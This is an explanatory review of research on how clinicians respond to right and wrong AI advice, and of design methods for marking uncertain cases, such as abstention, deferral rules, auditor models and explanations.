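Human-factors researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later found it in clinical decision support, as Sánchez (2026) recounts in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. In a much-cited medical example, published in 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each one a BI-RADS category, a standard grade for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category. The radiologists believed a new AI product had produced the suggestions, but the product did not exist. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

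When the suggestions were correct, readers at every level of experience chose the right category about 80% of the time. When the suggestions were wrong, inexperienced readers were right 19.8% of the time, moderately experienced readers 24.8% and very experienced readers 45.5%. These figures compare wrong advice with right advice, not with no advice, so they do not give a hold rate. Sánchez points out that the system made far more mistakes than those in clinical use and that no patient's care depended on the readings. The experiment shows that wrong advice can mislead radiologists, but not how often it would do so in routine screening.

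In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, which Sánchez also reviews, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert, so some of this susceptibility is not specific to AI. Missing advice can also do harm. In an eye-tracking study, ten breast-screening readers overlooked more of the cancers that the AI had failed to flag.

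Training did not prevent automation bias in a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in 2025. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group got the model's recommendations unaltered. For the other group, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of the physicians in both groups chose to consult the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

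Assessors who did not know which group a physician was in scored the reasoning at 84.9% on average with unaltered recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed set. The physicians' first-choice diagnoses were right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. If that whole difference in diagnoses came from the three altered cases, physicians still got about 62% of those right, so the errors misled a substantial minority. Sánchez notes that every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped.

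A clinician might also learn from her own patients that an AI is unreliable. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two online experiments with 105 and 118 physicians. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, one at a time, and decided whether to give each an invented drug. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity. After each decision, the physician learned whether the patient had recovered.

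The labels did not predict how well the drug worked. In the first experiment, 70% of patients in both groups recovered with it and 20% without it. Physicians nevertheless gave it to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. When later asked to rate its effectiveness from 0 to 100, they gave average ratings of 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct rating was 50 for both, so they overrated the drug mainly for the "highly sensitive" patients.

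In the second experiment, 70% of patients recovered whether or not they took the drug. The ratings should have been zero but averaged 67.6 and 47.2. The physicians' own treatment choices, which the AI's label had influenced, probably helped to mislead them. On average, a physician treated about 23 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and saw about 16 of them recover. About five of the six or seven untreated patients also recovered. The recovery rates were the same, but 16 recoveries after treatment make a stronger impression than five without it.

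Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to the AI may have been reasonable. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, and nobody had told them whether the system was validated or experimental. This justifies their treatment decisions better than it justifies their ratings, which they gave after seeing 60 outcomes. If doctors cannot discover that a label is useless under these simple conditions, they are unlikely to learn when to trust a real system from the few similar patients they see on a ward each month.

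*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) also found over-reliance in a pilot study of 59 nurses and nine physicians. Each participant read 21 short cases, each with an AI-written diagnosis and recommendation, and accepted or rejected the AI's advice. Eleven of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. After each case, participants learned whether the AI had been right and gained or lost ten points.

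Participants accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16.5% of the right ones, or about 13% if unanswered cases are not counted as rejections. They made the right choice 66% of the time, compared with 48% for someone who accepted everything, so they had some ability to tell right recommendations from wrong ones. The task was unusual for most of them, since nurses rarely accept or reject a diagnosis on their own. They also came from a paid online panel where members reported their own profession.

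In an exploratory analysis from the same study, participants generally trusted wrong recommendations less than right ones, but the difference was smaller in cases they found harder. This gives some support to probing borderline cases, meaning those where the clinician is unsure, instead of relying on a first impression of the advice.

### Experts who kept their own answers

Küper and colleagues found the opposite problem in a study of 223 dermatologists, recruited mostly through the professional association of German dermatologists, with an average of 15 years' experience. Each dermatologist looked at images of 24 skin lesions and rated each lesion from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant). They then saw the AI's rating on the same scale and could revise their own. The researchers told participants that the AI was 80% accurate, and made it wrong for 5 of the 24 lesions.

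The results resemble the worked example, except that the dermatologists rarely switched. Out of every 100 decisions, the dermatologist and the AI were both right at first in about 53, only the dermatologist was right in 11, only the AI in 26, and neither in 10. The switch rate was 10% (139 of the 1,384 decisions where only the AI was right), and the hold rate was 85.6% (487 of the 569 where only the dermatologist was right). Accuracy rose from about 64% to 65%, but copying the AI every time would have given 79%.

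The dermatologists gave up 14% of their right answers when the AI was wrong and only 10% of their wrong answers when it was right. On these counts, they showed no sign of telling good advice from bad. Their hold rate, the 85.6% of right answers they kept when the AI was wrong, is not enough to show good judgement, because a dermatologist who never changed an answer would have scored 100%.

The scoring explains some of that. Any answer between 41 and 60 counted as wrong, so a slight loss of confidence could turn a right answer into a wrong one, while correcting a wrong answer often meant moving across that whole range. The researchers also measured how far each dermatologist moved towards the AI's answer. On average, dermatologists moved about a tenth of the distance, for example from 30 to 35 when the AI's answer was 80. They moved only slightly further when the advice was right.

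Dermatologists who trusted the system more had a higher switch rate but a lower hold rate, while more experienced dermatologists showed the opposite pattern. Trust and experience therefore changed how willing they were to follow the system's advice, but did not clearly make them better at judging when to follow it.

Clinicians were more selective in a British study of antibiotic prescribing, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025 and summarised in CAMO-Net's *How AI decision support influences antibiotic prescribing*. Forty-two clinicians from 23 hospitals decided whether patients could switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics. Most of their decisions were similar with and without the AI, and they generally recognised and ignored wrong recommendations. They opened the AI's explanations in only 9% of cases, so they must usually have recognised the mistakes without them. They could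 also see the patient's data and a national decision aid.

When the AI advised staying with intravenous treatment, however, clinicians were significantly more likely to agree. In one of the 12 cases, most clinicians without the AI chose to switch to oral antibiotics, but most of those who saw both the AI and a guideline-based tool advise against switching chose not to. CAMO-Net goes too far in presenting the study as evidence against fears of automation bias. Participants described the prescribing culture as cautious, and the advice had the most effect when it favoured caution. Clinicians who would reject a mistaken recommendation to take a patient off a drip might well accept a mistaken one to continue it.

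*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* reports the most realistic experiment. Festor and colleagues brought 38 intensive care physicians into a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. For each of six sepsis patients, the physicians prescribed fluid and vasopressor, saw doses attributed to the AI but written by the researchers, and prescribed again. Two of the six recommendations were unsafe, meaning extreme overdoses or underdoses, and the first one shown was always safe.

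Physicians would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones from going to the patient automatically. The paper's abstract gives 92% for unsafe advice, but this figure also counts physicians who asked for a senior opinion. In half of the unsafe cases, the nurse then made three scripted attempts to change the physician's mind about stopping the AI. Two physicians, both junior, gave in and let an unsafe dose go ahead.

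This is good discrimination, but on a real ward most overrides could still concern safe advice. If only 1% of recommendations were unsafe and physicians stopped the same shares of safe and unsafe ones, then out of 1,000 recommendations they would stop about 8 of the 10 unsafe ones and 287 of the 990 safe ones. Nearly all of their overrides would concern safe advice. Not all of those would be mistakes, since a dose can be safe without being the best choice. But a hospital couldn't tell from its override count alone whether its doctors were being vigilant or rejecting advice needlessly.

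Evidence from real consultations is scarcer. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, compared the clinical notes of physicians who had help from a chatbot with those of physicians who did not. A computer classifier did little better than chance at telling the two sets apart. Copying from the chatbot should have made them distinguishable, so this is some evidence against wholesale copying. It doesn't show whether the physicians would have caught a wrong suggestion.

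### Why the experiments disagree

The dermatologists and the radiologists differed mainly in how readily they followed advice, which makes their behavior seem opposite. That is separate from how well they told good advice from bad. Four of the experiments provide enough data to compare responses to good and bad advice, though each used a different measure.

| Experiment | Share of advice that was wrong | When the advice was wrong | When the advice was right |
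|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of the last 40 | 20% to 46% of readings correct | About 80% of readings correct |
| Choudhury and colleagues | 11 of 21 | Rejected 50% | Rejected 16.5% |
| Küper and colleagues | 5 of 24 | Gave up 14% of right answers | Gave up 10% of wrong answers |
| *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* | 2 of 6 | Stopped 83% | Stopped 29% |

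The intensive care physicians were the best at telling safe advice from unsafe advice, probably because the errors contradicted what they could see. One unsafe recommendation was to sharply increase the vasopressor dose for a patient whose blood pressure was already high. The physicians did not look back at the monitor or chart more often after unsafe advice than after safe advice, so they seem to have recognised the danger from what they already knew about the patient. The researchers acknowledge that, because the doses were so extreme, their results may overstate how often doctors would stop a bad recommendation.

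A wrong BI-RADS category doesn't stand out like this. The main way to check one is to read the mammogram again, which is the task the radiologist wanted help with. Sánchez offers a similar hypothesis about language models, that checking a fluent diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one independently, but no experiment here tested it. In the drug experiments, people could see the error only by comparing recovery rates across dozens of patients.

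Expertise helps when it gives clinicians a firm answer of their own. The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, though still less than half the time. In the simulated ward, senior and junior physicians stopped similar shares of unsafe advice, but the juniors asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases and the seniors in 28%. With those requests counted, juniors stopped or escalated 94% of unsafe recommendations and seniors 91%. Juniors who doubt themselves can be about as safe as seniors if they have someone to ask. In the drug experiments, participants could not draw on expertise because the disease was fictional.

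It may also matter whether clinicians record their own decision before they see the advice. The dermatologists and the intensive care physicians had to do this, while the nurses and the physicians in the drug experiments saw the AI's output together with the case. Someone who has already marked a lesion as benign may want to defend that answer. But the intensive care physicians still changed their prescription in 46% of cases, so recording a decision first doesn't prevent the advice from influencing clinicians.

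The error rate of the advice explains less than one might expect about how people responded to it. The group that saw the most wrong advice had the most reason to be wary but accepted half of it, while the dermatologists, who saw the least, took little notice of any. Error rates matter more when applying the results to real systems, most of which are wrong less often. Rare mistakes harm fewer patients, but clinicians who rarely see one may stop checking for them. None of these experiments varied the error rate to test this.

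The ten correct suggestions at the start of the mammography study plausibly caused its result by building trust. The nurses' study offers a rough check, because its first four recommendations were right and the fifth was wrong. If early success had made participants too trusting, unusually many should have accepted the fifth. Only 28 of the 68 (41%) did, compared with 50% for wrong recommendations in general, but the fifth may just have been less convincing than later ones.

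The experiments differ in several of these ways at once, so nobody can tell how much each one contributes. Most likely, clinicians recognise a mistake when it conflicts with something they already know about the patient, but often miss it when they would have to redo the whole judgement to find it. If so, they can safely be left to ignore an absurd dose, but telling them to "trust it when trust is appropriate" gives them no way to recognise a plausible wrong diagnosis.

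### Stated trust and actual acceptance

After every case, Choudhury and colleagues asked participants how much they trusted the recommendation, combining three seven-point ratings into one score. Trust was 0.77 points lower for wrong recommendations, after adjustment for other differences, so participants as a group had some sense that the advice was wrong. They still accepted half of the wrong recommendations. The averages cannot show whether the same people doubted a recommendation and then accepted it, but the researchers suggest that someone might do so because the advice looked plausible, accepting it saved effort, or it was hard to check independently.

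Clinicians can also misjudge how advice affects them. In the antibiotic study, half the participants disagreed that the AI had changed their decisions, although clinicians as a group were less likely to switch patients to oral treatment when they had its support. In the first drug experiment, physicians who rated the AI as more reliable did not follow its labels more closely. Among the dermatologists, trust did predict how far they moved towards the advice, but it accounted for only about 6% of the variation.

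A doctor may also disagree with a recommended dose without thinking it dangerous, so Festor and colleagues asked physicians whether they agreed with a recommendation and, separately, whether they would stop it from reaching the patient.

Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies of clinicians and others working with AI. Of the 57 that measured trust, 41 relied mainly on participants' own reports. A hospital that surveys its staff in the same way may learn whether they like a new tool, but not how many wrong recommendations they accept.

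## How can a system mark the cases that need a closer look?

If clinicians often miss plausible mistakes, software could help by marking the outputs that most need checking. It must leave most unmarked, because people who see a warning with every prescription stop reading them. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020) reviewed 23 studies of the alerts that prescribing software shows for allergies, drug interactions, unusual doses and similar risks. Clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of the alerts, depending on the study.

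When clinicians override alerts, many researchers blame the alerts, which are often repetitive or irrelevant to the patient. *Learning from Disagreement* instead credits the clinicians, who may have information that the software lacks. Often both explanations are right. For example, one of the most common reasons clinicians gave for an override was that the patient had tolerated the drug before. In that case, the alert was poor and the override was sensible.

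Some alert overrides were mistakes. When pharmacists and doctors checked the records, they judged from 29.4% to 100% of overrides appropriate. In one study of outpatient prescribing, clinicians overrode 77% of allergy alerts and 78% of alerts about kidney function. Reviewers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney overrides. All five studies that looked at harm found more adverse drug events after inappropriate overrides.

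### The treatment threshold

One way to choose which cases to mark is to work out where a small error in the model's estimate would change the treatment. Let p be the probability that a patient has a disease, B the benefit of treating a sick patient and H the harm of treating a healthy one. Treatment brings an expected benefit of p × B and an expected harm of (1 − p) × H. It is worthwhile when

p × B > (1 − p) × H, which rearranges to p > H / (H + B).

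If the benefit is four times the harm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%. Suppose a model's estimates are usually within about 5 percentage points of the true probability. The results for three patients would then be as follows.

| Model's estimate | Likely range | Action | Most that a perfect check could save per 100 such patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Up to 8% | Don't treat | 12 H |
| 22% | 17% to 27% | Look more closely | 78 H |
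| 60% | 55% to 65% | Treat | 40 H |

For the patient at 22%, the likely range crosses the threshold, so the system should mark her case. A perfect test would also help more at 22% than at 3%, as the last column shows. If doctors treated 100 patients like her, 78 would suffer the harm of treatment without benefit, and a perfect test would spare them. At 3%, doctors would treat nobody, and a perfect test would find three sick patients in 100, who would each gain 4 H from treatment.

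The last column also shows why high stakes can justify a check far from the threshold. If H and B were both ten times as large, the threshold would stay at 20%, but every figure in the column would be ten times as large.

The method needs a calibrated probability, which means that about 22 of every 100 patients given an estimate of 22% have the disease. It also needs agreement on the harm (H) and benefit (B) of treatment. A clinician who thinks the benefit is only twice the harm has a threshold of 33%, so she would see the patient at 22% as a clear case for no treatment.

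When no option is known to be best, as in the choice between fluids and vasopressors, nobody can put reliable numbers on H and B, so the system has no threshold to compare the case with. The method also fails when a model is confidently wrong about an unfamiliar patient. The 5-point margin comes from patients like those the developers tested, but a model trained on adults might give a child an estimate of 3% that is off by 40 points. The system would then fail to mark a case that badly needs checking.

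### Estimating the model's uncertainty

Researchers have tried to detect AI errors by running several models on the same patient. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, trained five models to find bleeding in head scans and compared their answers with those of a commercial system on 2,919 scans. If all five agreed with the commercial system, the radiologist could have more confidence in its result. She should have less confidence if two or fewer agreed with a finding of bleeding, or if none agreed with a finding of no bleeding.

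All five models agreed with the commercial system on 138 (23%) of the 592 scans it got wrong. Most of those 138 scans showed either extremely subtle bleeding or something that closely resembled bleeding. Models trained for the same task can make the same mistakes, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it seems.

False alarms also matter more when the disease is rare. Fang and colleagues estimated what would happen if radiologists corrected every error among the flagged scans. When 30% of patients had bleeding, checking the doubtful all-clears improved accuracy on all-clears by 3.4%, with false alarms on 1.1% of scans. When only 5% had bleeding, the improvement fell to 0.41% and false alarms rose to 1.4%. A hospital might therefore want different settings for its emergency department and its outpatient clinic.

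Conformal prediction expresses uncertainty as a list of possible diagnoses or a range of values. The developer uses patients with known diagnoses, whose data were not used to train the model, to set a cut-off that keeps the true diagnosis on the list for, say, 90% of them. For each new patient, the system lists every diagnosis that passes the cut-off, and a long list marks an uncertain case.

The 90% guarantee is an average over all the groups of patients the developer might have used. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that it may lead inexperienced clinicians to rely on groups that are too small. If many hospitals each used 19 patients, about one in twelve would get lists that omitted the true diagnosis more than 20% of the time.

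Even a reliable list is hard to act on. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that the theory doesn't settle how best to use one. A list containing pneumonia and heart failure doesn't give the probability of either, so a doctor can't use it to judge whether either is likely enough to treat.

Clinicians may still like this kind of display. *Clinician-in-the-Loop Smart Home System to Detect Urinary Tract Infection Flare-Ups* (2025) surveyed 42 nurses, who rated calibrated ranges as clear, trustworthy and useful but disliked uncalibrated ones. One nurse would have been more inclined to use the system for diagnosis if the range had been narrower, but a narrower range helps only if the model is accurate enough to justify it. The survey did not test whether the ranges helped nurses decide which patients to examine.

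### Abstention

A system can also abstain, giving no prediction when it is too uncertain. Developers often report its accuracy on only the cases where it does give one. In *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, accuracy on one set of digestive-tract images was 68.3% overall and 85.2% for the quarter of images on which the model was most confident. The other three quarters had to go to experts. Even in the most confident quarter, the model's sensitivity was only 61%, so it missed many abnormalities. It would therefore be a serious mistake for a clinician to treat the absence of a flag as an all-clear.

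Such evaluations usually assume that when the AI abstains, clinicians decide as they would without it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* with 259 clinicians who treat hospital patients for acute respiratory failure. Its common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and a patient can have several at once. For each case, the clinicians decided whether to give antibiotics, diuretics, steroids or a combination.

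Each clinician saw three cases without AI and then six with it. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every prediction. For the other 134, they withheld all the wrong predictions and a few correct ones, and instead showed a message that the model was deferring to the clinician. These clinicians first had to confirm they understood that the model might or might not have predicted the condition in those cases, and that they should judge for themselves.

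On the treatment decisions where the AI was wrong or abstained, clinicians were right 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw its wrong predictions. Their accuracy partly recovered when the AI abstained instead. But clinicians who knew that the AI had abstained failed to treat sick patients more often than clinicians working without AI, especially if they had not used AI in their practice before. Perhaps they took the missing prediction as a weak sign that the disease was absent, though the experiment can't confirm this.

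Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreating acute respiratory failure may do more harm than overtreating it. If so, B is larger than H in the formula, and abstention could make treatment decisions more accurate but still leave patients worse off. The researchers also used the true diagnoses to decide what to withhold, so a real system would abstain less accurately.

A system that lacks information could ask for it instead of leaving the clinician to decide alone. A blood result might settle a case that would otherwise go to a busy doctor. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) tests language models on synthetic patients, letting them make a decision, ask for more information, or defer to a clinician. Researchers can check whether a diagnosis was right, but they have no clinically validated way to label a deferral as appropriate, so the study counts a deferral as no decision rather than as right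 or wrong.

### Learned rules for deferral

Uncertainty alone is an incomplete reason to hand over a case, because the clinician may do even worse on it than the AI. A learned deferral rule compares the two. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, built one called CoDoC, which works with an existing AI system without altering it:

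1. Collect past cases with the AI's confidence score, the clinicians' decision and the true diagnosis.
2. For each score, estimate how often the AI and the clinicians were right. Smooth the estimates across nearby scores, since there may be only a few hundred cancers to learn from.
3. Choose how to weigh missed cancers against false alarms.
4. Send a new case to clinicians if they have done better than the AI at that score, and use the AI's answer otherwise.

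If clinicians were right in 90% of past cases with scores near 0.4 and the AI was right in 80%, a new mammogram with that score would go to the clinicians. They would read it without seeing the AI's answer.

The main test used past mammograms from 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had a confirmed cancer within 39 months. In Britain, two readers examine each mammogram and a third may settle disagreements. This process had caught 67.6% of the cancers and cleared 96.1% of the other women. When CoDoC deferred to the same process, one setting caught 71.0% of the cancers and cleared 95.1% of the other women. A second setting caught 68.3% and cleared 96.9%, with about 200 fewer false alarms than the human process alone. Human readings fell by about 1.4 per woman.

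The results are impressive, but nobody used the rule in a clinic. The researchers combined the AI's answers with readings that clinicians had already made, so they had to assume that radiologists would read a mammogram the same way if they knew that the AI had deferred to them. Jabbour and colleagues give reason to doubt this, though their task was quite different. CoDoC also removes the clinician from the cases it does not defer, so nobody is there to contest the AI's answer. In tuberculosis screening, it helped with only three of five commercial AI systems, and the researchers showed that no deferral rule could have significantly improved the other two.

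In *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) added a third option to the rule, sending the case to a radiologist together with the AI's advice. They used 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without AI. Radiologists with AI advice were right 92.3% of the time, and the usual two-option rule did no better. The three-option rule was right 97.5% of the time and sent 38% of cases to radiologists.

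There are two reasons to be careful with that result. Different radiologists had read different X-rays, so the researchers pooled their readings and treated them as those of a single expert. Also, a rule based only on the condition in question, such as fluid around the lungs, did as well as any rule that also used the image or the AI's output. That rule could select which conditions to leave to the AI, but it couldn't identify which individual patients needed a closer look.

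The share of cases that reach a clinician depends on both the deferral rule and the hospital. In *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022) trained a deferral rule to also use the model's uncertainty. For fluid around the lungs, it deferred 36% of patients instead of 69%, with the same score on a combined measure of missed and false diagnoses. In *Simulating workload reduction with an AI-based prostate cancer detection pathway*, leaving the clearest scans to the AI would have cut radiologists' work by 20% at one centre, 10% at a second and not at all at a third.

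### Suppressing unreliable predictions

A system can suppress, or hide, predictions that are likely to be wrong, for example because the model performs badly for a particular group of patients. In *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) trained second models, called auditors, to find these predictions. One type of auditor uses a decision tree, which can pick out groups defined by features such as age and vital signs.

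The researchers tested the idea on hundreds of thousands of emergency visits to hospitals in Nashville and Boston. At triage, the AI predicted whether patients would die or be admitted to intensive care. At discharge, it predicted whether they would make another emergency visit within 30 days. The clinicians' original decisions came from the records, but a computer simulated how they would respond to the AI. In the simulation, clinicians changed their decisions only if the AI predicted a worse outcome than they had. When it did, they always changed their decisions for patients who were elderly, took many drugs, had five or more chronic conditions or had a severe complaint, and 20% of the time for everyone else.

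The table shows the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the bad outcome received a higher risk score than one without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Task and hospital | Clinician alone | AI alone | Clinician sees all predictions | Clinician with best suppression rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, Nashville | 0.772 | 0.868 | 0.796 | 0.784 |
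| Triage, Boston | 0.804 | 0.881 | 0.837 | 0.811 |
| Discharge, Nashville | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.814 | 0.914 |
| Discharge, Boston | 0.927 | 0.829 | 0.821 | 0.917 |

At triage, the AI was better than the clinicians, and hiding some of its predictions lost at least half of the benefit of showing them all. At discharge, the AI was worse, and hiding some predictions prevented most of the damage. But hiding some predictions beat the clinician working alone only in Nashville. In Boston, showing no AI predictions worked best. Before a hospital installs an auditor, it should find out whether its model is better than its clinicians at the task.

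Suppression could also be unfair. If a model is unreliable for one group of patients, hiding its predictions for them protects them from its errors but leaves them without the help that others receive. Brown and colleagues compared error rates by race, age and sex, and found that suppression was usually fairer than showing every prediction for the realistic model. They didn't test a model deliberately biased against one group.

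Unlike the real clinicians in Jabbour's study, the simulated clinicians never reacted to a missing prediction. Brown and colleagues also worry that users will learn that hidden predictions tend to be wrong and so trust the visible ones too much. If the patient population then changes and nobody updates the auditor, it will let through errors that clinicians have stopped looking for.

### Learning from overrides

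Developers could use clinicians' overrides to find where a system goes wrong. *Learning from Disagreement*, published in April 2026, proposes treating each override as preference data, a record that an expert preferred one action to another for a particular patient. Developers already train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers. The authors work for Altitude, a company whose chronic-care system is already in use, so they have a commercial interest in showing that such data are valuable. They have not yet reported tests of their framework's predictions.

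One paper divides overrides into five types because each calls for a different correction. Its main example is a recommendation to start an SGLT2 inhibitor, a drug that keeps many heart failure patients out of hospital.

| Type | Example | What should change |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The patient isn't taking her medication, but the chart doesn't say so | The information the system receives |
| Judgement | An experienced doctor objects because potassium is too high | The recommendation |
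| Workflow | There is no time to counsel the patient today | Nothing in the model |
| Protocol | The clinic requires a cardiologist's approval | The system's record of local rules |
| Capability | A nurse practitioner has never started this drug | The support offered to the clinician |

Suppose 35 of 50 clinicians reject the drug because they lack experience with it. A system that counted votes would stop recommending a good treatment. The authors call this suppression bias, which has nothing to do with the auditors described above. Their remedy is to give each clinician's choices a weight of

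β₀ + β₁ × κ,

where κ is her estimated capability from 0 to 1, and β₀ and β₁ are constants that the developer chooses. Let κ be 0.2 for the 35 who refuse and 0.9 for the 15 who accept. With β₀ = 0.1 and β₁ = 1, the refusals weigh 10.5 in total and the acceptances 15, so the system keeps the recommendation. With β₀ = 1, the totals are 42 and 28.5, and the system drops it after all. The remedy works only if the developer chooses suitable constants.

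The method also depends on measuring capability fairly. It rates a clinician as more capable when the current model predicts her choices well, so a doctor who notices something that the model and most of her colleagues miss could receive a low rating, and her overrides would count for less. If the most highly rated clinicians share a mistaken habit, or treat minority patients differently without a medical reason, the system will learn that too.

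An override may be wrong, as many of the kidney-alert overrides were. The paper proposes checking the model against what later happened to patients and rejecting it if the actions it rates higher are associated with worse outcomes. This is a sensible safeguard, but outcomes in patient records are as hard to interpret here as for sepsis treatment.

The hardest error to find would be a good recommendation that the system has stopped making. If clinicians refer too few patients to cardiologists, their overrides will train the system to suggest fewer referrals. Clinicians then have fewer suggestions to override, so the override rate falls and the system appears to be improving, while patients who needed a cardiologist go unnoticed. The authors recommend auditing the system against clinical guidelines and periodically bringing back recommendations it now ranks low.

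## Do explanations help clinicians to tell good advice from bad?

When a system flags a case for a closer look, developers usually give the clinician an explanation to examine. They hope that a doctor who can see what the model used will notice when it is wrong. *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Amann, Blasimme and colleagues, 2020) makes this argument for decision support systems. Even a well-tested system makes mistakes, so doctors will sometimes disagree with it. A doctor who can check whether the factors behind a recommendation make clinical sense has a way to find out whether she or the system is mistaken.

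One example is a model from Mount Sinai hospital that used X-rays to pick out high-risk patients. It worked very well there but badly elsewhere, because it had learned to recognise the X-ray machine the hospital used for intensive care patients. An explanation that pointed to traces of the machine would have revealed this.

Amann and colleagues tell this as a story about developers, who can study explanations for hundreds of patients before they release a model. A doctor sees one patient's explanation at a time. For her to catch a mistake, three things must hold:

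- The explanation is faithful, meaning that it describes what the model actually used.
- The mistake shows in the explanation.
- The doctor knows enough to recognise the mistake and has time to look for it.

Whether the second condition is met depends on the kind of mistake. A systematic error affects a whole type of patient, often because the training data did not represent them. A random error comes from noise, such as an imperfect measurement. Amann and colleagues expect explanations to help mostly with systematic errors. Suppose a sepsis model relies on lactate, blood pressure and age, and underestimates one patient's risk because of a noisy reading. The feature attribution will list the same three sensible variables as for patients the model gets right, so it gives the doctor no reason to object.

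They also concede that doctors will rarely have time to work out in depth why they disagree with a system. They still conclude that explanations are an ethical requirement, but their argument is conceptual, and finding out how often the three conditions hold requires experiments.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

A clinician can judge whether an explanation is plausible, meaning that it makes sense to her, but she usually can't tell whether it is faithful to how the model works. If the Mount Sinai model had come with a heatmap that highlighted the lungs, the heatmap would have looked reasonable and hidden the fault. A faithful heatmap would have looked absurd, which could have alerted the clinician to the fault.

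Faithful explanations can also make good advice look bad. In the prescribing experiment with the AI Clinician, several doctors commented that the variables in the feature attribution did not seem physiologically plausible. Nagendran and colleagues point out that such a model may be valuable because it finds patterns that doctors don't normally see. A faithful explanation of one of those patterns will look odd, so doctors who reject all advice with odd-looking explanations will also reject some of the best advice.

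Most explanations of complex models are approximations, and two methods can explain the same prediction differently. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) showed 14 intensive care clinicians in Australia two conflicting explanations of a correct prediction that a patient would deteriorate. One explanation gave most weight to the vital sign that triggered the alarm, while the other did not include that sign among its three main factors. On a ward, a clinician would normally see only one explanation and would not know the other existed. A senior doctor judged the explanations by their plausibility, preferring one because "it fits with my ground truth".

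### Experiments with wrong advice

In an early experiment, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues asked 220 clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for fictional patients (*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, 2021). Each clinician made five choices without advice and twelve with a recommendation, and four of the twelve recommendations were deliberately poor. Five experts had scored each drug for each patient as a best (1), fair (0.5) or poor (0) choice.

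Some recommendations came without an explanation. Others came with a "placebo", a statement only that the system had used the patient's diagnostic codes. A third group came with four items from the patient's history that had supposedly influenced the model, and a fourth came with prescribing rules, such as favouring a sedating drug for a patient with insomnia.

| Explanation | Average score, right advice | Average score, wrong advice |
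|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Items from the history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Clinicians scored 0.357 without advice. They did worst, at 0.262, when wrong advice was explained with items from the history, and only then did they score significantly lower than without advice. They scored 0.298 when wrong advice came without an explanation, but a gap that small could easily be chance, so it doesn't show that the explanation made wrong advice more harmful. It is safer to conclude that no explanation protected clinicians from wrong advice. Their confidence stayed between 3.6 and 3.7 out of 5 whether the advice was right, wrong or absent.

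The researchers had invented the recommendations, so no explanation could show how a model had reached them. The prescribing rules still gave clinicians medical knowledge to check the recommendations against. When the advice was wrong, clinicians scored highest with these rules, though again the margin could be due to chance.

Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations help clinicians spot systematic errors in AI advice. Their experiment used nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, two of which were presented without AI to establish each clinician's baseline (HealthDay, 2023). According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone. Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when clinicians saw a standard model's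 predictions with explanations. Accuracy fell by 11.3 points when they saw predictions from a systematically biased model, and adding explanations did not make up for this loss.

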